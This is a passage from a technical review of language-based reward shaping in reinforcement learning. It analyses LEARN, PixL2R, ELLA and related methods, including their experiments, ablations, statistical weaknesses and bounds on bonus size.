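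The results for individual tasks are better evidence. For each task, Goyal and colleagues plotted each agent's total successes against its training steps and measured the area under the curve. If two agents reach the same total, the one whose successes came earlier has the larger area. By this measure, language gave a statistically significant improvement on 11 of the 15 tasks, made no significant difference on three, and worsened performance on one. Chance alone would be very unlikely to produce 11 improvements.

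The group also stopped training after 500,000 steps and let each agent play for another 10,000 steps with its policy fixed. The agents trained with language did significantly better in 8 of the 15 tasks, so the benefit was more widespread during training than at the end. An agent trained without language can catch up once it has found the goal often enough.

### What the network took the words to mean

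The extra reward might have raised the success count by changing how the agent explored in a way that had little to do with the instruction. To investigate this, Goyal and colleagues recorded the action-frequency vector and LEARN's prediction at every step of training. For each of the eight actions, they then calculated the Spearman correlation between that action's frequency and the prediction. This correlation compares rankings, so +1 means that the prediction was always higher when the agent had used the action more, and −1 means that it was always lower.

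In task 4, where the descriptions refer to a ladder, LEARN's predictions followed the action of climbing it. The network had learned only that the player had usually been climbing when people wrote "ladder" or something similar, and it had never received a picture of a ladder.

Task 6 shows what happens when a description leaves out part of the route. The agent has to go left and then down a ladder. Two of the three workers mentioned both parts, but the third wrote only "move to the left and go under the skulls", and with this description the agent did no better than with no language at all. The reason may be how the vector is calculated. If an agent makes 20 moves to the left and then 10 down, the share of left moves drops from 1 to 0.67. Given a description that mentions going left but not climbing down, the network would then score the agent's actions as a worse match. The potential would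 fall, and the agent would lose reward while doing exactly what the task requires. A person given the same description would go left, see the ladder and probably work out the rest.

In task 14, LEARN's network had grounded "jump" badly, so the reward didn't encourage the described moves, and the agent learned more slowly than it did without language. The training data may have made the word hard to learn. A jump takes only a brief button press, while walking takes many time steps, so even a clip built around a jump may have a vector that consists mostly of "left" or "right".

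Policy invariance didn't protect the agent here because it doesn't limit how long learning takes. A misleading potential leads the agent to try the wrong moves, and correcting that uses up part of its 500,000 steps.

The correlations need careful interpretation because the eight shares always add up to 1 once the agent has moved, so more of one action means less of the others. If LEARN gives high scores for going left, "right" can show a negative correlation even if the network has learned nothing about that word. Together, the correlations show which mixtures of moves the network rewarded, but they can't isolate the meaning of a single word.

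### What a count of moves leaves out

The encoder processes the words of a sentence in order, but the vector doesn't record the order of the agent's moves. Going left and then down gives the same eight numbers as going down and then left, so LEARN can't check whether an agent has followed the steps of an instruction in order. Cao and colleagues raise the same objection, and add that instructions such as "Go towards the key" depend on where things are in the room.

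The vector also records only the agent's actions, not their effects. An agent that holds "left" against a wall builds up the same count as one that walks across the room. The reward soon shrinks to almost nothing because the share of left moves can't rise above 1, but the agent still receives it without getting closer to the goal.

Goyal suggests that this crude measure helped in 11 tasks because most objects in the game allow only one kind of interaction. A player climbs a ladder and jumps over a skull, so the object's name almost determines which button to press. LEARN later did poorly on BabyAI, a set of grid-world tasks. *ELLA* (2021) suggests this is because individual actions there reveal less about the instruction.

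This also makes the test in unfamiliar rooms less demanding than it sounds. LEARN's input doesn't include the room's layout, so a new layout can't mislead it, and "left" and "down" correspond to the same joystick moves in every room. The test still shows that the network can handle sentences from new workers about new routes, which is more than the synonym test in StarCraft II established.

Counting also requires a fixed list of actions, which a robot arm doesn't have because it can move by any amount in any direction. Goyal, Niekum and Mooney (2020) point out that this rules out most robotics tasks. Their later method, *PixL2R*, uses images instead.

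### How hard was the test?

All 15 tasks are short pieces of the game. Agents without language reached the goal about 900 times on average, while the plain A3C agent in Kaplan and colleagues' experiment scored nothing in the full game after 200 million frames. The task reward in LEARN's experiment was sparse, but random exploration could often find it. The results therefore mainly show that language can speed up an agent that would have learned anyway. They provide much less evidence about goals that an agent would otherwise never reach, and the fading reward gives some reason to doubt that LEARN would help an agent reach them.

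The main comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the language from the effect of the move preferences that LEARN extracts from it. The instruction stays the same throughout a training run, so within a run LEARN is just a function of eight numbers. For task 6, a programmer could write a similar function by hand in a few minutes, one that assigns a higher potential to more "left" and "down" moves. An agent trained with that function would be a useful comparison. If it did as well as one trained with LEARN, the benefit of language would be that people who can't program could use the method, which Goyal and colleagues give as one of their main aims.

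Even so, someone first has to pay for the 6,870 descriptions that LEARN trains on. After that, each new task in Montezuma's Revenge needs only one more sentence. A different game would need its own recordings and thousands of new descriptions, which Cao and colleagues consider a serious obstacle to using the method more widely.

Goyal and colleagues didn't compare LEARN with a novelty bonus, which needs no descriptions. Montezuma's Revenge was already a common benchmark for such bonuses, as *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) notes. One of the best known is random network distillation (RND), which gives the agent more reward for screens unlike those it has seen before. Huang and colleagues later used PPO with RND as the baseline for their experiments in the game. LEARN's baseline was PPO with the task reward alone, so its 69% advantage is over an agent that had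 no help with exploration.

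## Does it help if the reward model sees the scene as well as the actions?

When a robot is told to push a green button, the correct moves depend on whether the button is on the left or the right, so a count of its moves can't show whether it is following the instruction. Goyal and colleagues acknowledged that LEARN has this limit.

Counting actions is also less practical for robot arms. In Meta-World, a collection of simulated tabletop tasks, each action consists of four numbers: three for the position of the robot's hand and one for the force on its gripper. Dividing each number's range into ten bins would make the actions countable, but there would be 10,000 combinations, and the counts still wouldn't show where the button is.

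PixL2R (Pixels and Language to Reward), the successor to LEARN, scores video instead. It doesn't receive the actions, so it has to infer the robot's movements from changes between frames.

### From three cameras to one score

Three simulated cameras film the table from different angles, so if the arm hides the button from one camera, another may still show it. For each camera, a separate convolutional neural network (CNN), which detects patterns in images, turns every frame into a list of numbers. The program joins the three lists from each moment into one, and an LSTM processes the joined lists in order. A second LSTM processes the sentence, and further layers combine the two results into a relatedness score between −1 and +1.

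The potential is this score itself, and the shaping reward is calculated from it as in LEARN. If the hand moves towards the wrong object and the score falls, the agent loses reward.

### Scoring an unfinished attempt

The training videos show completed tasks, but the agent needs a reward while it is still moving, so Goyal and colleagues cut them off at random points. They first labelled each shortened video RELATED or UNRELATED, as in LEARN. But in the first few frames, the hand may be moving towards both the button and a faucet behind it, and the images don't show which one it will touch. In early tests, adding these ambiguous examples made the network worse at judging complete videos.

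Their solution was to replace the label with a number that grows as the video continues:

target = s × (l / L)

Here s is +1 if the sentence matches the video and −1 if it doesn't, l is the number of frames shown, and L is the number in the full video. Suppose the robot takes 130 frames to push the button and the network receives the first 52, or 40% of the video. The target is then 0.4 for "push the green button" and −0.4 for a sentence about the faucet.

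Training minimises the squared difference between the score and the target. The table shows the penalty for a network that can't tell whether the sentence matches. Such a network predicts 0 when its target is the number, and gives each label a probability of 50% when its targets are the labels. The standard penalty for labels is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct one.

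| Share of video shown | Possible targets | Penalty with the number | Penalty with the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | +0.05 or −0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.69 |
| 40% | +0.4 or −0.4 | 0.16 | 0.69 |
| 100% | +1 or −1 | 1 | 0.69 |

The labels penalise uncertainty equally at every stage, while the number hardly penalises it at the start, when nobody could know the answer.

The score combines confidence with progress. If the network assigns a 90% probability to the sentence matching the video, and the video is 40% complete, the best prediction is 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × (−0.4) = 0.32. The score can rise because the task has advanced or because it has become clearer which object the robot is heading for.

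However, the target measures elapsed time, which is only a rough guide to progress. In their survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that a robot may spend a long time searching or aligning its hand, then finish a major step suddenly. It can also undo its own work. PixL2R's training videos all show successful runs, so the target always rises when the sentence matches the video.

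In *ReWiND*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) use a similar target but also train on footage that runs backwards from a random point. In the reversed part, a robot that had grasped a cup appears to drop it, and the target value decreases. They tested whether the model ranked failed, nearly successful and successful attempts in the right order. The rank correlation was 0.82 when training included reversed footage and 0.56 when it didn't.

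### Choosing the wrong sentences

The network also needs videos paired with sentences that don't match. If the program picked these sentences at random, most would name an object that wasn't on the table, and the network could do well just by checking whether the named object was present. Its score would then stay the same whatever the robot did, so it would give the agent no guidance.

Goyal and colleagues avoided this by choosing a sentence about another object in the same scene. For example, if the robot pushes a button near a faucet, the sentence might be an instruction to turn on the faucet. Both objects are visible, so the network has to detect which one the robot is handling. When a scene contained only one object, they used a sentence from any of the other tasks.

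In *Video-Language Critic*, Alakuijala, McLean and colleagues (2024) found that a later reward model could use the same shortcut, partly matching videos to captions by linking the objects named in the captions to those in the videos. They therefore selected their model using 19 test scenes in which the robot reaches for different objects from the same starting arrangement.

PixL2R's rule for choosing wrong sentences produces few examples that contrast two tasks on the same object. Four of its nine objects have two tasks each, such as opening and closing a window. In a scene with several objects, the wrong sentence always concerns a different object, so a video of a window opening is never paired with the instruction to close it. Such pairs can come only from single-object scenes, where they would make up about one in twelve mismatched pairs if the program picks evenly among the other tasks.

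The network still seems to have learned something about these verbs. Goyal and colleagues measured how strongly each word affected the prediction error, scaled so that the most influential word in a sentence scored 1. "Open" scored 0.83 in "open the window", while "push" scored 0.53 in "push the green button", where the object allows only one action.

### The Meta-World experiment

The experiment used 13 tasks, with 100 scenarios for each. Each scenario places the task's object at a random spot on the table, usually with other objects around it. For each of the 1,300 scenarios, the researchers trained a policy using Meta-World's hand-written reward and recorded one video of the robot completing the task. Human demonstrations would also have worked, but both methods require solving many tasks before the language reward is available.

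Mechanical Turk workers wrote 520 descriptions, about 40 per task. Most mention only the object the robot handles, so the group could pair a description with any scenario for the same task. The descriptions contain just 264 different words. Some descriptions are ambiguous: one worker wrote "Push the green button" for one task, and another wrote "push in the green button" for the coffee maker.

The test set had three scenarios per task, 39 in all. These had new layouts and descriptions, but the 13 tasks were the same as in training, so the experiment doesn't show whether PixL2R works on tasks it wasn't trained on.

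The agents trained with PPO for 500,000 steps, using either a sparse reward for completing the task or Meta-World's hand-written dense reward, which gives feedback throughout the attempt. The group ran both versions 15 times in each scenario and kept the 16 scenarios where the dense reward produced significantly more successes. They then trained agents with the language reward added, using three descriptions and five runs for each description.

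Adding language to the sparse reward increased the average number of successes (p = 0.007), a difference that would be very unlikely if language had no effect. Adding it to the dense reward raised the average from 79.4 successes per run to 126.9, a 60% increase (p = 0.034). This second result is weaker and would miss the usual threshold after a standard correction for making two comparisons. The agents were still far from mastering the tasks. Episodes lasted at most 500 steps, so each run had at least 1,000 attempts, and 126.9 successes is at most 13% of them.

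Goyal and colleagues suggest that language could improve on the rewards hand-written for each task because those rewards were poorly tuned. Later changes to Meta-World give this some support. *Context Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Neuromodulation* (2021) reports that Meta-World's developers rewrote many of the rewards after users raised problems. In *Meta-World+* (2025), McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues found that agents learning many tasks at once did better with the new rewards. But they attribute this largely to reward sizes being more similar across tasks, which wouldn't matter to PixL2R's agents because each learned only one task. Language might still add less to a better hand-written reward.

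### What the choice of 16 scenarios does to the claim

The selection removed 23 of the 39 scenarios. Goyal and colleagues presume that these were either easy enough to learn from the sparse reward or too hard to learn in 500,000 steps even with the dense reward. Selecting scenarios this way is a reasonable way to test whether language can help where better feedback is known to help. It doesn't show how much language helps on a typical task, and the average gain across all 39 scenarios would probably be smaller.

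Alakuijala and colleagues also kept only tasks that a dense reward could solve, but they included easy ones. Their language reward raised the success rate from 62% to 91% on the 13 harder tasks and from 53% to 65% on the 12 easier ones. In some easy tasks, such as pressing a handle, agents learned so quickly from the sparse reward that there was little left to improve.

The selection may also have exaggerated the gain over the sparse reward. A scenario was more likely to qualify if its 15 sparse runs happened to go badly. If the group reused those runs as the baseline, as the matching number of runs suggests, the baseline is a little too low. Lucky dense runs also helped a scenario qualify, so the dense-reward results may be a little too high and the 60% gain slightly understated for these 16 scenarios.

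A more basic problem is that someone with a new task can't tell whether it belongs in the favourable group without writing a dense reward and testing it, which is the work that using language was supposed to avoid.

### Which parts of PixL2R mattered?

Goyal and colleagues then changed one part of the model at a time. All these agents also received the dense reward, and each p-value is for a comparison with agents that received only the dense reward.

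| Version | Successes per run | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Dense reward alone | 79.4 | – |
| Full PixL2R | 126.9 | 0.034 |
| Last frame only | 133.5 | 0.011 |
| Word order ignored | 138.3 | 0.0004 |
| Frame order ignored | 78.4 | 0.96 |
| One camera | 100.4 | 0.38 |
| RELATED/UNRELATED labels | 102.0 | 0.64 |

Ignoring word order did no harm, probably because a few key words are enough to identify one of 13 tasks. The last frame was also enough, so the network didn't need the robot's history in these tasks. It would need that history in other tasks, such as the one in the survey by Zhang and colleagues where a robot has to move several objects and the first and second picks look almost the same.

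Averaging the frames without regard to order removed the whole benefit. The reason may be that each new frame has little effect on the average late in an episode. After 50 frames, a new one makes up only 2% of the average, much as a new action barely changes LEARN's counts by then. Goyal and colleagues instead explain that unordered frames don't show which way the robot is moving. That seems less likely, because the last frame alone doesn't show this either, and it worked well.

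The versions with one camera and with the original labels both did worse than the full model. But the group tested them only against the dense reward, so the p-values don't establish that three cameras beat one or that the new target beats the original labels. No version used actions instead of images, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from seeing the scene.

### Video in Montezuma's Revenge

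Cao and colleagues made a more direct comparison by giving LEARN video input on its original 15 tasks. Their model, Ext-LEARN, takes 15 evenly spaced frames from each three-second clip. Pretrained networks turn the frames and the sentence into numbers, which are processed by two transformers, networks that relate the items in a sequence to one another. A final network then predicts whether the clip matches the sentence.

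Cao and colleagues' model was right 67% of the time, compared with 82% for LEARN and 50% for guessing, but the tests differed. Some of LEARN's mismatched examples used random moves, which are probably easy to spot, while Cao and colleagues took each wrong sentence from another part of the same recording.

Agents trained with Ext-LEARN completed their task about 1,760 times on average, compared with about 1,500 for LEARN and 800 to 850 without language. They reached LEARN's final total after about 420,000 steps instead of 500,000. In the easy task 4, successes rose from almost 12,000 to 14,000, and in the harder task 6 from about 90 to 120. Task 4 again accounts for about half of the average gain, but the improvement is still about 18% without it.

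The statistics are too weak to show whether video caused this improvement. Cao and colleagues report no significance test for it, and they used LEARN's published results as their baseline, so differences in code or settings could explain a gain of this size. They also mention 10 test sets, which is hard to reconcile with 15 tasks. The evidence that LEARN outperforms agents without language is stronger and includes significance tests for each task.

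### New ways to be wrong

Images help most clearly by extending language shaping to robot arms and to instructions whose correct moves depend on the layout. They also introduce errors that don't arise when a model only counts moves, for example when an object is hidden. In ReWiND, Zhang and colleagues recorded a robot successfully scrubbing a plate with a sponge, but their model's scores tracked its progress poorly. They suspect that the hidden sponge, poor camera angles, and the lack of two-armed robots in much of the training data contributed.

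A model can also score a promising scene as a finished task. *ProgressCompass* (2026) tested recent models on videos that were cut short, with progress measured from 0 to 100. TOPReward was off by an average of 50.3 points, RoboMeter by 32.7, and the paper's own new model by 7.3. When the instruction came from an unrelated task, so that the correct score was always 0, three of the older models were off by 25 to 49 points. The test used only 15 examples, but these are serious errors for a shaping reward, since an agent could be rewarded for stopping early or for doing a different task. Huang and colleagues had already found such false positive rewards in 2024, in a PixL2R-style model that receives only the current frame.

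## How does ELLA learn which small tasks to reward?

In the narration experiments, someone had to write a list of steps for every task. ELLA (Exploration through Learned Language Abstraction; Mirchandani, Karamcheti and Sadigh, 2021) also gives an agent bonuses for finished steps, but it learns during training which steps to reward. It starts with a fixed set of simple instructions, such as "go to the red ball", which serve as subtasks. While the agent practises harder instructions, such as "put the red ball next to the green key", a classifier learns which subtasks are relevant to each one.

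Subtasks only have to support a task, not cover every step of it. To put the red ball beside the key, the agent must go to the ball, pick it up, carry it and put it down, but the stock of instructions covers only the first of these actions. With ELLA, the agent finds the others by ordinary trial and error, starting next to the ball. Some earlier methods needed a full list of parts in advance because they assumed that every task divides completely into subtasks, as "go to the red ball and then go to the blue ball" does.

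The experiments use BabyAI. Each episode places coloured balls, boxes and keys at random, including some irrelevant to the task. The agent sees only part of the grid and gets no task reward until it completes the whole instruction.

### Recognising a finished subtask

ELLA's termination classifier takes the agent's current observation and one subtask, and predicts whether the agent has just completed that subtask. Mirchandani and colleagues trained the classifier before the agent started learning. They used BabyAI's built-in expert program to complete 15,000 subtasks. The last observation of each run became a positive example, and a random earlier one became a negative example. They created more negative examples by pairing each last observation with 35 subtasks that didn't match it. The simplest environment has 36 subtasks, so the classifier for that environment learned to tell each one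 from all the others.

The classifier was right on 99% of a test set with equal numbers of positive and negative examples. That accuracy may not be enough, because the program checks every subtask at every step, and an episode in the simplest environment lasts up to 128 steps. If each check on an unfinished subtask had an independent 1% chance of error, the chance of at least one false detection in 128 steps would be 1 − 0.99¹²⁸, or about 72%. Real errors probably cluster, since the agent's view changes little between steps, but ELLA still needs a way to discard false detections.

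### What successful episodes have in common

The relevance classifier takes two sentences, a task and a subtask, and predicts whether the subtask supports the task. It doesn't receive the agent's observations. The classifier is a Siamese network, which runs both sentences through the same encoder and compares the results.

Nobody labels the training data for this classifier. Whenever the agent completes a task, the program lists the subtasks that it also completed along the way and stores the list with the task. If the agent later succeeds at the same task again, the program keeps only the subtasks on both lists. Suppose the task is "put the red ball next to the green key":

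- In the first successful episode, the agent goes to a yellow box, the red ball and a blue key.
- In the second, it goes to a grey ball and the red ball.

Only "go to the red ball" appears in both, so the program drops the other three. The method works because the objects move between episodes, so the agent makes different detours each time. The program can also drop "go to the green key", because the agent may put the ball down beside the key without going up to the key.

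Intersecting the lists also removes most false detections, since one survives only if the termination classifier makes the same mistake in every successful episode. Missed detections do more damage. If the stored list contains the red ball and the yellow box, and the classifier detects only the box in the next success, the ball is dropped. It can return only if a later intersection is empty, because the program then stores the latest list instead. The relevance classifier should correct some of these mistakes, because it learns from all the tasks together. If hundreds of other "put next" tasks are paired with going to the first object named, one bad list shouldn't matter much.

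The classifier has no successes to learn from at the beginning, so Mirchandani and colleagues train it in advance to accept every pair of task and subtask. If it started by rejecting every subtask, the agent would get no bonuses until it had solved a task by chance. At first the agent gets a bonus for going to any object. As successes accumulate, the program updates the classifier after every 50 rounds of policy training, and the bonuses narrow to the relevant subtasks.

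### Taking the bonuses back

The agent gets a bonus λ the first time it completes each relevant subtask in an episode. If it completes several on the same step, it gets only one λ. The agent therefore can't collect more bonuses by repeating a subtask, but it could still increase its reward by taking a detour past a few extra objects.

ELLA removes that incentive through neutralization. When an episode ends in success, the program subtracts all the bonuses from the final reward:

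final reward = r_N − Σ γ^(t−N) λ

Here N is the last step, r_N is the task reward, and the sum covers every step t on which the agent got a bonus. A bonus received early counts for more in the return, so the program uses the power of γ to subtract more than λ and cancel it.

For example, let λ = 0.25 and γ = 0.99, and suppose the agent gets bonuses at steps 12 and 25 and completes the task at step 40 for a reward of 14.375. The deductions are 0.25 × 0.99⁻²⁸ = 0.331 and 0.25 × 0.99⁻¹⁵ = 0.291, so the final reward is about 13.75. Discounted to the start of the episode, the bonuses and the deductions each total 0.416, so the successful episode has the same return as it would have had without shaping.

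ELLA neutralizes bonuses only in successful episodes, so an episode in which the agent finds the red ball and then runs out of time is worth more than one in which it finds nothing. If ELLA also subtracted the bonuses from failed episodes, they would all be worth zero, and the agent might lose the help it needs before its first success.

### How large can the bonus be?

Since failed episodes keep their bonuses, λ has to be small enough that failing never pays better than solving the task well. Mirchandani and colleagues use this bound:

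λ < γ^H · r_H / |G|

H is the time limit, r_H is the task reward for succeeding on the last step, and |G| is the number of subtasks. The numerator is the least a success can be worth. An agent that fails can collect at most |G| bonuses, so the bound keeps their total below that minimum.

In PutNext-Room, the simplest environment, H is 128 and there are 36 subtasks. BabyAI's reward for success at step t is 1 − 0.9t/H, which the experiments multiply by 20, so r_H = 20 × 0.1 = 2. With γ = 0.99, the bound is

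0.99¹²⁸ × 2 / 36 ≈ 0.276 × 2 / 36 ≈ 0.015

This agrees with the value in the paper. The limit is very cautious because an optimal agent wouldn't need all 128 steps to carry a ball across a room seven squares wide. If an optimal agent always finishes sooner, its success is worth more and λ can be larger. The table shows the bound recalculated under the assumptions in *ELLA* and the values used in the experiment.

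| Optimal agent finishes within | Task reward at that step | Bound on λ | Value used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 steps | 2.0 | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| 100 steps | 5.9 | 0.060 | 0.05 |
| 40 steps | 14.4 | 0.267 | 0.25 |

The researchers compared these three values with no shaping and with much larger bonuses of 3, 5 and 10. The safest value, 0.015, hardly changed how fast the agent learned, while 0.05 and 0.25 were more useful. The largest values distracted the agent from the task and made learning unstable. At λ = 10, going to one object at step 10 and another at step 20 earns a discounted total of about 17, while completing the task at step 40 earns 9.6, so the agent does better by visiting the two objects and deliberately not finishing the task.

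The main experiments used a bonus of 0.25 in four environments and 0.5 in the other two. The bonuses that helped were therefore well above the cautious limit. ELLA's guarantee of policy invariance depends on knowing roughly how fast an optimal agent can finish.

A bonus of 0.25 can also give an agent that is still slow a negative reward for completing the task. Suppose it collects three bonuses at steps 10, 20 and 30 and completes the task at step 128. The task reward is 2, but the deduction for the three bonuses is 2.23, so its final reward is −0.23. An early success like this would teach the agent to avoid finishing. When the agent finishes faster, the task reward exceeds the deduction, which may be why the agents still learned.

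### Results in six environments

Mirchandani and colleagues trained agents with PPO alone, with LEARN and with ELLA. The environments with "Room" in their names have one 7 × 7 room, and those with "Maze" have two such rooms joined by a door.

| Environment | Example task | Number of tasks | Subtasks | Effect of ELLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PutNext-Room | put the blue key next to the yellow ball | 306 | go to | faster |
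| PutNext-Maze | put the yellow ball next to a purple key | 1,440 | go to | faster, with a larger gain |
| Unlock-Maze | open the green door | 6 | pick up | faster |
| Open&Pick-Maze | open the yellow door and pick up the grey ball | 216 | go to, open | faster |
| Combo-Maze | pick up the green ball | 1,266 | go to | none |
| Sequence-Maze | open the grey door after you put the yellow ball next to a purple key | over 1.5 million | go to | marginal |

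These results come from learning curves averaged over only three runs per method, without significance tests. LEARN's original experiment had 30 runs for each task. Large differences between the curves are probably real, but the small gain in Sequence-Maze could be due to chance.

The two PutNext environments fit the earlier corridor example. Going to the right object is a waypoint to the goal, and this waypoint saves more time in two rooms than in one because an agent acting at random takes longer to come across the object.

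In Unlock-Maze, the agent can open the locked door only while holding a key of the same colour. Without shaping, picking up the key earns nothing, and an agent exploring at random seldom picks up the right key and then takes it to the door. From the start, ELLA rewards picking things up. Since there are only six tasks, one for each colour of door, the agent soon repeats each one, and the lists narrow to the matching key.

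Open&Pick-Maze has more relevant subtasks per task. For example, "Open the yellow door and pick up the blue box" involves going to the door, opening it and going to the box. This makes it harder to learn which subtasks are relevant, but the agent still learned faster with ELLA than without it.

Combo-Maze mixes three kinds of task: opening a door, picking up an object, and putting one object next to another. For the first two, an agent that has reached the right object needs only one more action, so finding the bonus is almost as hard as finding the task reward. In the corridor of 20 squares, this is like adding a reward on square 19, which cuts the average search from 400 steps to 362. This explains only part of the result, because Combo-Maze also includes "put next" tasks, and the same bonuses helped with those elsewhere. Perhaps the easier tasks had already taught the agent to go to objects,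 so it no longer needed a bonus for that.

### Why Sequence-Maze stayed hard

A Sequence-Maze task combines two other tasks and specifies their order. There are over 1.5 million possible instructions, so the agent rarely gets the same one twice and the program seldom has two lists to intersect. The stored lists became shorter during training in PutNext-Maze, and the relevance classifier became very accurate, whereas in Sequence-Maze the lists grew longer and the classifier was less accurate, so the agent kept getting bonuses for objects unrelated to its task. Mirchandani and colleagues suggest that this explains the marginal gain.

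ELLA's ablation casts doubt on the explanation that irrelevant bonuses were the main obstacle. In Sequence-Maze, the agent did about as well with an oracle that always gives the right answer as it did with the learned relevance classifier. If irrelevant bonuses had been the main obstacle, the oracle should have helped.

The difficulty may arise because the agent has to work out from a long instruction which of two jobs comes first. ELLA's bonuses don't depend on order, so going to the object for the second job earns the same λ as going to the object for the first. A pointer would enforce the order, but somebody would have to write the list of steps. Mirchandani and colleagues propose extending the relevance classifier to learn the order. They also found that agents in Sequence-Maze learned faster when ELLA was combined with RIDE, a novelty bonus.

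### Why LEARN did poorly

LEARN scores only the proportion of each type of move the agent makes. In BabyAI, the objects are in new places each episode and the agent moves by turning and stepping forward, so it may reach the red ball with the same mix of moves that took it to the blue box in the previous episode. The proportions are therefore weak evidence of which object the agent is heading for.

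The comparison also put LEARN at a disadvantage. Mirchandani and colleagues trained it on 15,000 episodes of the expert program completing subtasks, then used it to score agents working on the full tasks. A classifier trained on "go to the red ball" won't necessarily give sensible scores for "put the red ball next to the green key". LEARN's original experiment used the same kind of instruction for training and testing.

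ELLA is designed for this difference, because it uses the termination classifier only on subtasks and learns during training how those subtasks relate to the full tasks. The experiment shows that ELLA makes better use of examples of simple behaviour, but not how well LEARN would perform with descriptions of the full tasks, which would require demonstrations of those tasks.

### How good do the classifiers have to be?

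A second ablation varied the amount of training data for the termination classifier, using Open&Pick-Maze.

| Training examples | Result |
|---|---|
| 15,000 | full benefit |
| 2,000 | no loss |
| 500 | slower learning |
| 100 | learning fails (classifier 66% accurate) |

The agent can therefore tolerate some errors, but it does worse with a poor classifier than with no bonuses. When the classifier is 66% accurate, on a test where guessing would score 50%, the agent gets bonuses for many tasks it hasn't done. The lists from successful episodes also fill up with false detections, so the relevance classifier learns from bad data.

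Knowing exactly which subtasks were relevant mattered less. Mirchandani and colleagues tested an oracle with this knowledge in four environments, and it did slightly better than the learned classifier in three. ELLA rewards subtasks generously at first. To imitate this, they rewarded every subtask for the first 2.5 million frames before switching to the oracle, and found that this initial phase helped.

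The ablations don't show whether ELLA needs a relevance classifier, because they don't include an agent that gets bonuses for every subtask throughout training. If such an agent did nearly as well, most of ELLA's benefit would come from encouraging the agent to approach and handle objects, and a subtask's relevance to the task would matter little. The oracle's small advantage shows that the learned classifier is good enough, but not how much worse the agent would do without one.

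### What ELLA needs from people

BabyAI's expert program supplied every labelled end state, so collecting the data took almost no effort. On a real robot, someone would have to collect and label perhaps 2,000 examples for each family of subtasks. Mirchandani and colleagues argue that people can label simple steps quickly, and that one set of labels can support many tasks. They acknowledge that ELLA is less practical when examples take a lot of work to collect.

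BabyAI generates its instructions from templates, so the language is much simpler than the sentences in LEARN's dataset. PutNext-Room, for instance, has 306 tasks because each of 18 kinds of object (three shapes in six colours) can be put next to any of the other 17. The words in a task exactly match the words in its subtasks, so the relevance classifier could do well by learning that the first object in "put X next to Y" is the one to go to. The experiments don't test whether it would connect "fetch me the crimson ball" with "go to the red ball".

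### Choosing subtasks with a language model

More recent systems often ask a language model to name the subtasks, so the agent doesn't have to succeed before learning which ones are relevant. *StructRL* (Yin, Woo et al., 2026) applies this to robots in simulated kitchens. For packing a lunch box, the language model lists opening the box, adding the chicken, adding the apple and closing the box. It also specifies that the two foods can be added in either order but closing the box comes last. Each subtask earns at most one bonus, and only if the agent has already completed the subtasks that must come before it.

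The parts of this reward were tested on 16 long tasks, using a robot model that had already learned from human demonstrations. With a reward only for completing the whole task, the model succeeded in 41.3% of attempts. Fixed subtask bonuses raised this to 47.4%. Giving larger bonuses for faster completion and enforcing the subtask order raised it to 49.2%. Most of the gain came from having bonuses at all, much as in BuildMarines.

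Yin and colleagues also varied how finely the language model divided the tasks:

| Average subtasks per task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40.2% |
| 1 | 45.9% |
| 5 | 50.4% |
| 52 | 37.6% |

With 52 subtasks, the robot did worse than with none. One reason is that many of the extra subtasks were small movements that didn't show progress. Another is that the bonuses could add up to more than the reward for the task itself. At the default settings, a subtask completed at the speed of the human demonstrations earns 0.3, so 52 of them earn 15.6, while completing the task earns 2. ELLA's bound guards against this by dividing the permitted bonus by the number of subtasks.

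A language model's choice of words can also make the system fail. Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, had a language model plan the steps for a grid-world task in which the agent uses a key to open a door. A simple program checked for completed steps by looking for phrases such as "unlock the door". The model wrote steps such as "Turn left to face east again", which matched none of the phrases, and the program registered no completed steps in three training runs. The agents succeeded in 9.3% of episodes, compared with 28.1% for plain PPO, although training was too short for either result to mean much.

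The group had also switched off the shaping reward to save computing time, so the experiment tested only the planning. In a separate check on 20 tasks, the model's plans included about 55% of the steps a person had listed, plus about five unnecessary steps each. ELLA avoids this mismatch because its subtasks come from a fixed list that the termination classifier already recognises.

### Replacing the termination classifier

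Yin and colleagues check each subtask against the simulator's record of where everything is. This requires no training examples, but the record isn't available on a real robot. *Subgoal Graph-Augmented Planning for LLM-Guided Open-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly compares changes in the game state with written conditions for each subtask, such as having placed a table. Other systems use a pretrained model for this check. In *Assessing the Zero-Shot Capabilities of LLMs for Action Evaluation in RL* (2024), a language model proposes subtasks and judges from a text description whether the agent has just completed one. *Generalizable Dense Reward for Long-Horizon Robotic Tasks* (2026) uses a vision-language model to check subtasks from images.

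*Skill-Latent Rewards* (Shoaeinaeini and Harrison, 2026) adapts CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, to recognise which subtask the agent is working on. CLIP chose the correct label for 80.9% of the training images before adaptation and for all of them after only 30 small updates. The labels come from the simulator, so this method also needs labelled states. Agents trained this way learned faster than plain PPO in a key-and-door task, but PPO eventually matched them and sometimes finished about 5% higher.

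That method chooses its subtasks by training an agent with each candidate list and keeping the list that works best. A list of three subtasks (pick up the key, open the door, reach the goal) worked better than a list of five that also included walking to the key and walking to the door. ELLA gets a similar result from ordinary training, without separate trial runs.

*Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses neither labelled end states nor fixed bonuses. Instead, a language model writes two short programs for each robot task. One identifies the current subtask from the positions of the objects and the robot's hand, and the other measures progress through the whole task, which serves as the potential function. On two of the hardest tasks, including lifting a peg upright, agents trained this way succeeded almost every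 time, while those using earlier language-model methods stayed below 15%. The programs need exact positions from a simulator, so they can't work from camera images alone.

Like ELLA, *Select-to-Act* (Zhang, Koziak and Guo, 2026) learns from experience what is relevant. Its agent plays a grid-world game in which it has to read a document to learn how to defeat monsters. Every ten steps, a selector picks the sentence that seems most useful in the current situation and passes it to the policy. The choice can therefore change during a game, whereas ELLA decides once per task which subtasks matter. With naturally worded sentences in random order, the agent won 79% of games with one monster, compared with 63% for the best earlier method, and 29% with two monsters, compared with 24%. Choosing a new sentence at every step made the results worse and less consistent, probably because the agent had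 no time to act on one piece of advice before getting another.

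## Does language shaping change the optimal policy?

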